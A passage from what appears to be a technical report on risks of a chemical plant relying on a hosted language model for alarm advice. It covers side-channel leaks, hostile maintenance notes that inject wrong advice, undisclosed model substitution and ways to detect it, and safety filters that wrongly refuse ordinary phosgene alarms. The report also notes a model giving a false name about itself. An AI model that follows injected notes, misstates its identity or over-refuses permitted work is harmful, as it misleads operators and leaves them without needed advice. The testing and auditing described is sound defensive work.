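In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic about existing defences. They examined seven common ways of deploying a model and found full defences in only one. In tests on medical and legal applications, they recovered an average of about 70% of the information in each conversation. To use their method, the attacker must first use the same application and store examples of its traffic. An outsider can't do that with the plant's advice service, but could send invented alarms to the same hosted model and collect rougher examples.

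Zhang and colleagues also say that OpenAI padded replies only on its chat website and not in its API, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's description of the fix. An operator can check for padding by recording the encrypted replies to its own requests and seeing whether their sizes vary when the text is the same.

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) later confirmed that the leak isn't limited to one topic. They recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open models, using six kinds of prompt such as summaries and computer code. From the reply traffic alone, their classifiers identified the kind of prompt 67% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. (The abstract gives 76.7%, but the detailed results don't support that figure.) Using only the size and timing of the request, the classifiers were right 52% of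 the time. Pouryousef and colleagues ran the models on their own server, so they didn't test the commercial providers' fixes.

### Hiding the plant's traffic

The plant loses almost nothing by turning off streaming, because the application has to check the complete reply against the approved list before showing any of it. With streaming off, an observer sees little more than each reply's total size and delay. The proxy could also pad all its requests to the same size if its software supports this.

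Neither step hides the number of requests. The plant normally sends one about every seven minutes, but ten a minute during a serious upset. Anyone on the network path can count them without training a classifier, and might learn that the control room is busy or that production is about to stop. To hide an upset completely, the proxy would have to send ten requests a minute all the time, using dummy requests when there were no alarms. The provider would then bill for 14,400 requests a day, 72 times the normal number. A leased line is probably a better use of the money because fewer people could watch the traffic.

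### Which risks zoning lowers

Zoning considerably lowers the risk of data theft. If a hidden instruction takes effect, the plant's machines have almost nowhere to send the data, and the proxy limits how much can leave through the permitted connection. Zoning also keeps bad advice from reaching the controllers. It doesn't affect how long the provider stores a prompt, and it does very little to limit what an observer can infer from the plant's requests once they are outside the network. It also doesn't make a hostile note less likely to produce bad advice, because the note and the advice both travel over permitted connections.

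Supporters of zoning can reply that bad advice on a separate screen does little harm. The plant could test this by letting a skilled tester write maintenance notes, with no other access, and counting the attempts needed to get wrong advice past the approved list. A pass rate on a fixed set of notes would be much less informative. If 299 hostile notes all fail, this supports a success rate below 1% only for similar notes, and a real attacker would keep changing the text until something worked.

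The plant could then use the wrong advice produced by the successful notes in its simulator trials. If the staff find the true cause about as quickly with that advice as with none, the zones and the approved list are probably enough for this service. If they take much longer, the plant should stop sending free-text notes to the model, even though the advice will be less useful without them.

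## Does calling a named model guarantee how it behaves?

Simulator trials and hostile notes can show how the model behaved on the day of the test. The plant would then rely on those results for months, while its application kept sending the same model name with every request. The provider decides what that name refers to, and several things can change while the name and the format of the replies stay the same.

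### What can change behind an unchanged name

| What changes | Example | Does a dated version name rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider points a general name at a newer model | Usually |
| Numerical precision | The provider stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 | Only if the provider promises it |
| Serving software | An update changes how the program picks the next token | No |
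| Hidden instructions | The provider adds a line asking for shorter answers | No |
| Safety filters | A filter starts to block text about toxic gases | No |
| Routing | Some requests go to another model or to a wrongly configured server | No |

Providers make many of these changes for ordinary commercial reasons. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, note that a smaller or compressed model needs less memory and computing power, and that a provider may move requests to another version when the first is busy. Quantisation, which compresses a model by storing its weights in fewer bits, usually changes the answers only slightly, but staff at the plant could not predict which answers would change.

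### Dated versions and notice of retirement

Many providers sell a model under two kinds of name. An alias, such as one ending in "latest", moves to each new release. A dated name, such as claude-sonnet-4-20250514, refers to one fixed set of weights. The plant should use a fixed name, because the model behind an alias could change between two shifts. In 2025, Google promised in its documentation to give two weeks' notice by email before moving a "latest" alias, which is too short for a plant that tests a model for six months. Some undated names are also fixed, so the operator has to look up what each provider's names mean.

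Providers eventually retire fixed model versions. In 2025, Anthropic promised customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and Microsoft promised the same for the generally available OpenAI models in its cloud. OpenAI published a shutdown date for each model it was retiring, and gave about three months' notice for the preview of GPT-4.5. Providers revise these terms, so the operator should check the current ones.

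Sixty days is even less than the 76 days that OpenAI proposed for Cursor, so the plant should start testing a successor as soon as the provider releases it. Even then, if a version stays on sale for 18 months, the plant can use it for at most 12 months after testing.

### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same request should in theory produce the same reply each time.

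Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, reports sending one request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times to an open-weights Qwen model at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

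The cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. Because of rounding, a different order can slightly change the result. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that small change can switch which one is chosen, and all the text after it may then differ. If "Compare the sensor with the gauge" and "Check the cooling valve" were almost equally likely, the advice in the control room could depend on how many other customers were using the server at that moment.

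The researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 replies were then identical. The change made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for serving models, have since added similar modes. An operator that runs its own model could switch one on, but the customer of a hosted model has to wait for the provider to offer it.

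Repeatable replies would make faults easier to investigate, though a model can also repeat a wrong answer. If replies aren't repeatable, a changed reply is not evidence that the provider has changed the model. Cai and colleagues ran open models on several commercial services and on their own machines, with the models set to always choose the most likely token. Across 100 questions, the services' replies never exactly matched the local ones.

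### Faults in the provider's servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is the most detailed public account of a fixed model performing worse. Three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made some of Claude's replies worse between August and early September 2025. Anthropic attributes the trouble entirely to these faults and says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

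The first was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version that accepted much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic sent more requests to those servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Some customers were affected more than others because once a request had reached a wrong server, its follow-ups tended to go there too.

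The rate also depended on where the customer bought the model. It peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

In the second fault, a wrong setting occasionally made the software give a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English reply. In the third, a bug in a compiler sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration.

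At the example plant, the application would probably reject a reply containing Thai characters, and staff would notice them if it didn't. The third fault is more worrying. If the software dropped the most likely next token, and that token began the words "cooling valve", the model might recommend, in good English, another action on the approved list.

Anthropic began its investigation in late August and deployed a fix for the routing error on 4 September, but the fix did not reach every platform until 18 September. Its tests had missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The compiler fault was also inconsistent, so the same request could succeed once and fail the next time. At a fault rate of 0.8%, the plant would have received about 1.6 affected replies a day for more than three weeks without warning. Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously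 on the systems that serve customers.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had similar problems in 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, the company lowered the assistant's default reasoning effort on 4 March to make it faster, and reversed this on 7 April after users complained. A change to stored data on 26 March introduced a bug, which Anthropic fixed on 10 April. On 16 April it added a hidden instruction to shorten answers, then removed the instruction four days later because, combined with other changes, it had made the code worse.

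None of those three changes involved new weights. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says its API, which the plant would use, was unaffected. An operator whose supplier builds the model into a finished product would have less protection, because the supplier can also change the instructions and settings.

InfoQ (2026) explains why Anthropic's checks failed again. Its staff were using different builds from its customers, the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and the test set was too narrow to reveal a 3% drop in quality. Stella Laurenzo, a customer, had more success when she analysed 6,852 of her own session files and found that Claude had begun to edit code before researching it properly. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her audit, but it closely matches the symptoms she reported. The plant could analyse its log of requests and replies in the same way.

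### Refusals and rerouting

Providers filter requests for help with chemical weapons, and a chemical plant's ordinary alarms can resemble those requests. "Phosgene pressure rising, how do we stop the release?" is a sensible question in a control room, but a filter receives only the text, without that context.

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it acknowledged that its filters for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers sometimes flagged harmless text. If the filters interrupted a conversation in its chat application, users could continue it with the older Sonnet 4. Anthropic's API marks a refusal by these filters with a code that a program can detect.

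A refusal is inconvenient but safe at the example plant, because the application shows "No advice" and the number of the written procedure. Switching to another model is worse, because untested advice would appear on the screen. Many services name the model in a field of the reply, so the application should log that field and discard any reply with an unexpected name. This catches declared switches but doesn't protect against a dishonest intermediary, which can write the expected name in the field.

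Measured rates of false refusals are scarce. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that an experimental set of filters raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of ordinary chatbot traffic. At the plant's rate of 6,000 requests a month, that would be about 23 extra refusals a month. The true number could be far higher, because the plant's requests concern reactors full of toxic gas, a subject few chatbot users ask about.

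An average refusal rate would also hide which alarms are refused. Suppose 1% of the plant's alarms concern its most toxic material and the filter blocks half of those. Those refusals are only 0.5% of all alarms, but they leave staff without advice in half of the alarms about that material. The engineers should therefore send old alarms about each hazardous substance through the service and count the refusals separately. Replacing the substance's name with a general description might reduce refusals, but the advice would then not cover its particular hazards. A provider may also relax a filter for a customer whose business it has checked.

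### Testing for a substituted model

The provider could also serve a cheaper model without disclosing it. Cai and colleagues state the problem as a choice between two hypotheses. Let *P*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that a model gives reply *y* to request *x*.

- H₀: *P*_service(*y* | *x*) = *P*_claimed(*y* | *x*) for every request the customer might send
- H₁: *P*_service(*y* | *x*) ≠ *P*_claimed(*y* | *x*) for at least some of those requests

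The customer can't see these probabilities, so it has to collect replies from the service and from a trusted copy of the claimed model and compare the two samples. One method counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. With *k* as that count, it calculates

MMD² = average *k* within the claimed sample + average *k* within the service's sample − 2 × average *k* between the samples

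The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test compares agreement within each sample of replies with agreement between the samples. Suppose two replies from the claimed model agree at 20 of 50 positions on average, two from the service agree at 22, and one from each agree at 18. The test statistic is 20 + 22 − (2 × 18) = 6. Its expected value is zero if the same model produced both samples, which is the null hypothesis, H₀. To check whether 6 could be chance, the tester shuffles all the replies into two random groups 1,000 times and recalculates the statistic each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more, the tester rejects H₀.

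Cai and colleagues tried this and several other methods on open models, mostly to see whether a customer could detect quantisation.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise the model's style | Between 49% and 52% correct, which is no better than guessing |
| Ask the model what it is | A hidden instruction often made it give a false name, and its answers about size and precision were unreliable |
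| Compare scores on a standard exam | 78.2% for a 70-billion-parameter model at full precision and 77.8% after compression |
| Compare two samples with MMD | No better than chance when a fifth of the replies came from the compressed model |
| Compare the probabilities of individual tokens | The strongest signal, but it needs a trusted copy and a provider that reveals the probabilities |

The classifier result applies to compression, whereas in earlier research by others, a similar classifier could tell different companies' models apart about 98% of the time. Plant operators could therefore expect to detect a crude substitution, such as another company's model, but miss a subtle one, such as a compressed version of the same model. The small difference in average exam scores is weak evidence of how the compressed model handles a rare alarm.

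### Why an honest change can look like substitution

A provider may change a setting that it is entitled to change, and the replies will then differ from the tester's sample even though the weights are the same. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in coding assistants, whose providers control settings such as the reasoning mode and the hidden instructions. When a service that was honestly running the Qwen3.5-27B model switched reasoning off, three of the six published tests wrongly reported a substitution every time.

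When the researchers compared honest services only with their default setting, quadrupling the amount of testing raised the average rate of false accusations from 23.7% to 37.0%. This is expected, because the replies do differ and a larger sample makes the difference clearer. Loosening the test doesn't help either, because some honest changes altered the assistant's behaviour more than three modified versions of the weights did.

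CertClaim starts from a list of the settings that the provider may use. The tester collects replies from the claimed model in each setting and calculates *p*, the probability of evidence at least this unusual from an honest service in that setting. It concludes that the provider has substituted the model only if

the largest *p* across all permitted settings ≤ 0.05

All the evidence must also fit the same permitted setting. Otherwise, a compressed model could go undetected because its working style fits one permitted setting and its answers to probes fit another.

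Lu and colleagues' test kept false accusations within the limit in all 18 combinations of model, assistant and task, while each earlier test failed in at least a third of the combinations it was tried on. When a service sent a quarter of its traffic to a cheaper model (30% for some models), one round of testing caught between 71% and 100% of cases, depending on the model. The test missed some models made by blending the claimed model's weights with those of a closely related model.

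The plant could use the idea by writing the permitted settings, including the precision, into its contract. The test is harder to use. For a closed model, Lu and colleagues assume that the tester can collect reference replies from the developer's own service, although in their experiments they reached the closed models through a commercial gateway. A plant that buys through a cloud company could collect replies from the developer, but one that buys directly from the developer would be comparing the service with itself, so its only independent reference would be its own record of earlier replies.

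Test requests also need to resemble ordinary ones, because a dishonest provider that recognises them could send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheap one. After seeing ten leaked tests, a simple classifier could recognise at least 99.6% of the artificial tasks. When the testers used real problems from the same software projects as ordinary customers, it recognised at most 1.1%. The plant should therefore test with real past alarms, in the usual format and with a few details altered.

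### A watermark in the reply

If the provider cooperates, testing becomes much easier. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose hiding a signature in the short summary of reasoning that some services send with an answer. An outside auditor gives each model a secret list containing about 30% of its vocabulary, and a small add-on makes the model favour those tokens in its summaries. The auditor counts the tokens from the list and calculates

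*Z* = (count − usual count for that model) ÷ usual spread

Suppose 100-token summaries from the claimed model contain an average of 50 listed tokens, with a standard deviation of 5. A summary with 32 would be 3.6 standard deviations below that average, so a different model probably wrote it.

When set to wrongly flag honest services 1% of the time, the test detected 97.5% to 100% of substitutions on average, depending on the subject. The models had at most seven billion parameters, far fewer than the models a plant would probably buy. Quantisation was harder to detect in the smallest model, where the test caught as few as 3.6% of cases. Translating the summaries into another language and back lowered the average detection rate to 79%. A provider that trained a substitute to imitate the signature escaped detection up to 63% of the time.

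Another problem is that the signature is in the summary, not in the advice the plant uses. The provider could write the summary with the claimed model and the advice with another, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the test wouldn't detect the use of separate systems.

### How many probes it takes

Even a perfect probe can't reveal a switch on a request it doesn't sample. If a share *s* of requests goes to another model at random, the chance that *n* probes all miss it is (1 − *s*)ⁿ. For 1% of requests and 100 probes, this is

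0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If a probe recognises the other model only half the time, the chance rises to about 61%. The table uses the formula for perfect probes, with the shares from Anthropic's account of its routing error.

| Share of requests affected | Chance that 100 probes miss it | Probes needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 16% (worst hour) | Almost none | 18 |
| 1% (for comparison) | 37% | 299 |
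| 0.8% (at first) | 45% | 373 |
| 0.18% (peak on Bedrock) | 84% | 1,663 |
| 0.0004% (upper limit on Vertex AI) | More than 99.9% | About 749,000 |

These figures assume random routing. If a filter sends only alarms that mention phosgene to another model, probes about cooling water won't reveal it, however many are sent. Probes sent at quiet times will also miss a provider that switches models only when it is busy.

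Under the kind of calculation used for safety integrity levels, 3,000 independent trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. That result applies only to the model version and mix of alarms tested. Sending 60 alarms 50 times each doesn't count as 3,000 independent trials.

The mix of test alarms matters most for rare dangers. Suppose one test alarm in 100 involves a stuck cooling valve, so the 3,000 trials include 30 of them. Passing all 30 supports a failure rate below about 9.5% for that kind of alarm, which is almost a hundred times higher than the overall limit. If a real upset consists mainly of cooling failures, the 9.5% limit applies.

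### Proof of which model ran

A provider could use attestation to prove what it is running, so the operator wouldn't have to guess. AEGIS uses attestation for the proxy, but it can also cover the program and weights on the model's server, which lets the operator compare their hashes with the ones it expects.

Cai and colleagues consider this the most robust defence against hidden substitution and found that it reduced performance only modestly. On one NVIDIA H100 processor running an eight-billion-parameter model, protection reduced total output by less than 3% when 64 requests ran at once. The delay before the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. These 2025 figures are for a small model, and results could differ for a model spread across many processors.

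Availability is the bigger obstacle. Some smaller companies sell attested access to open-weights models, so the plant could get a fixed model without buying a server like Bonn's. Lu and colleagues write that users of coding services, including those that sell the leading closed models, still can't rely on attestation and have to test the service from outside.

A cryptographic proof can show that a calculation used particular weights without revealing them and without trusting the hardware's maker, but it is much slower. zkLLM (2024) reports proving times of up to 15 minutes for one run of a 13-billion-parameter model. The plant's application waits 40 seconds at most, so such a proof could help an accident investigation but couldn't be ready before the advice arrives.

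With a closed model, the plant couldn't inspect the weights behind the hash, but it could confirm that they were the ones it had tested. That would provide much of the version control that functional safety requires and hosted models lack. The serving program is harder to keep unchanged. During Anthropic's compiler fault, an attestation would have correctly identified which program was running, but not that it was faulty. A customer that compared hashes would have seen a change on about 25 August and could have repeated its tests. But if a provider updated its software every week, the hash would change every week too, and no plant could test each version for six months.

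Even if every hash matches, the model could still wrongly identify the new sensor as the fault when the cooling valve is stuck, so the plant's operators have to measure for themselves how often its advice is wrong.

### A regression test for the plant

A regression test repeats known cases after a change to see whether anything has become worse. The plant could build one from 600 past alarms. For each alarm, its engineers would mark which first actions are acceptable and which are dangerous. The set should include plenty of cases involving rare hazards, misleading maintenance notes and toxic substances, even if these are uncommon in the plant's records.

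Before each version change, the engineers would do the following:

1. Send all 600 alarms to the old and new versions through the real proxy, with the settings the control room uses. Anthropic's staff missed faults partly because they were using different builds from their customers.
2. Repeat each alarm five times, spread over different hours, because identical requests can get different answers.
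3. Score the recommended action and ignore the wording. Count refusals, late replies and format errors separately.
4. Compare the two versions alarm by alarm, counting an alarm as correct only if all five replies are acceptable.
5. Run the new version in the background for two weeks on live alarms, about 2,800 in all, without showing its advice to the staff.

The comparison in step 4 is much more sensitive than comparing two averages. Suppose the old version gets 540 of 600 alarms right and the new one gets 522, a fall from 90% to 87%. If the plant tested each version on different alarms, it would need about 1,800 per version to have an 80% chance of detecting such a drop. If it tests both on the same 600, it can look only at the alarms that just one version got right. If the old version alone was right on 30 and the new one alone on 12, two equally good versions would produce a split at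 least that uneven only about 0.8% of the time.

If the new version recommends a dangerous action where the old one didn't, the plant should keep the old version until the engineers understand why, even if the new one scores better overall. Running 600 alarms five times on each version would use about 9 million tokens in total, as much as the plant normally uses in a month.

After the change, the application can send one test alarm every five minutes, or 288 a day. This would more than double the plant's token use, so the engineers would have to raise the alert threshold on its account and the proxy's daily data limit. They should also pause the tests during an upset, when the staff need the capacity.

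These continuous tests will catch a small change more slowly than a large one. Suppose the model normally gets 2% of the test alarms wrong, about six a day, and the total varies by two or three from day to day. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests and makes half of those replies wrong would add about one wrong answer a day. The engineers would need several weeks of results to be confident of a change. Anthropic's routing error had been running for 24 days when it suddenly grew worse. Even in the worst hour, the plant would have sent 12 tests and seen about one extra wrong answer.

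The plant should decide beforehand how it will respond to a failed test, because the engineers will be reluctant to switch off a service that the staff like. One workable rule is to suspend the advice immediately if the model gives a dangerous answer to a test alarm it had always handled safely, and to investigate within a day if the weekly number of wrong answers rises well above its usual range.
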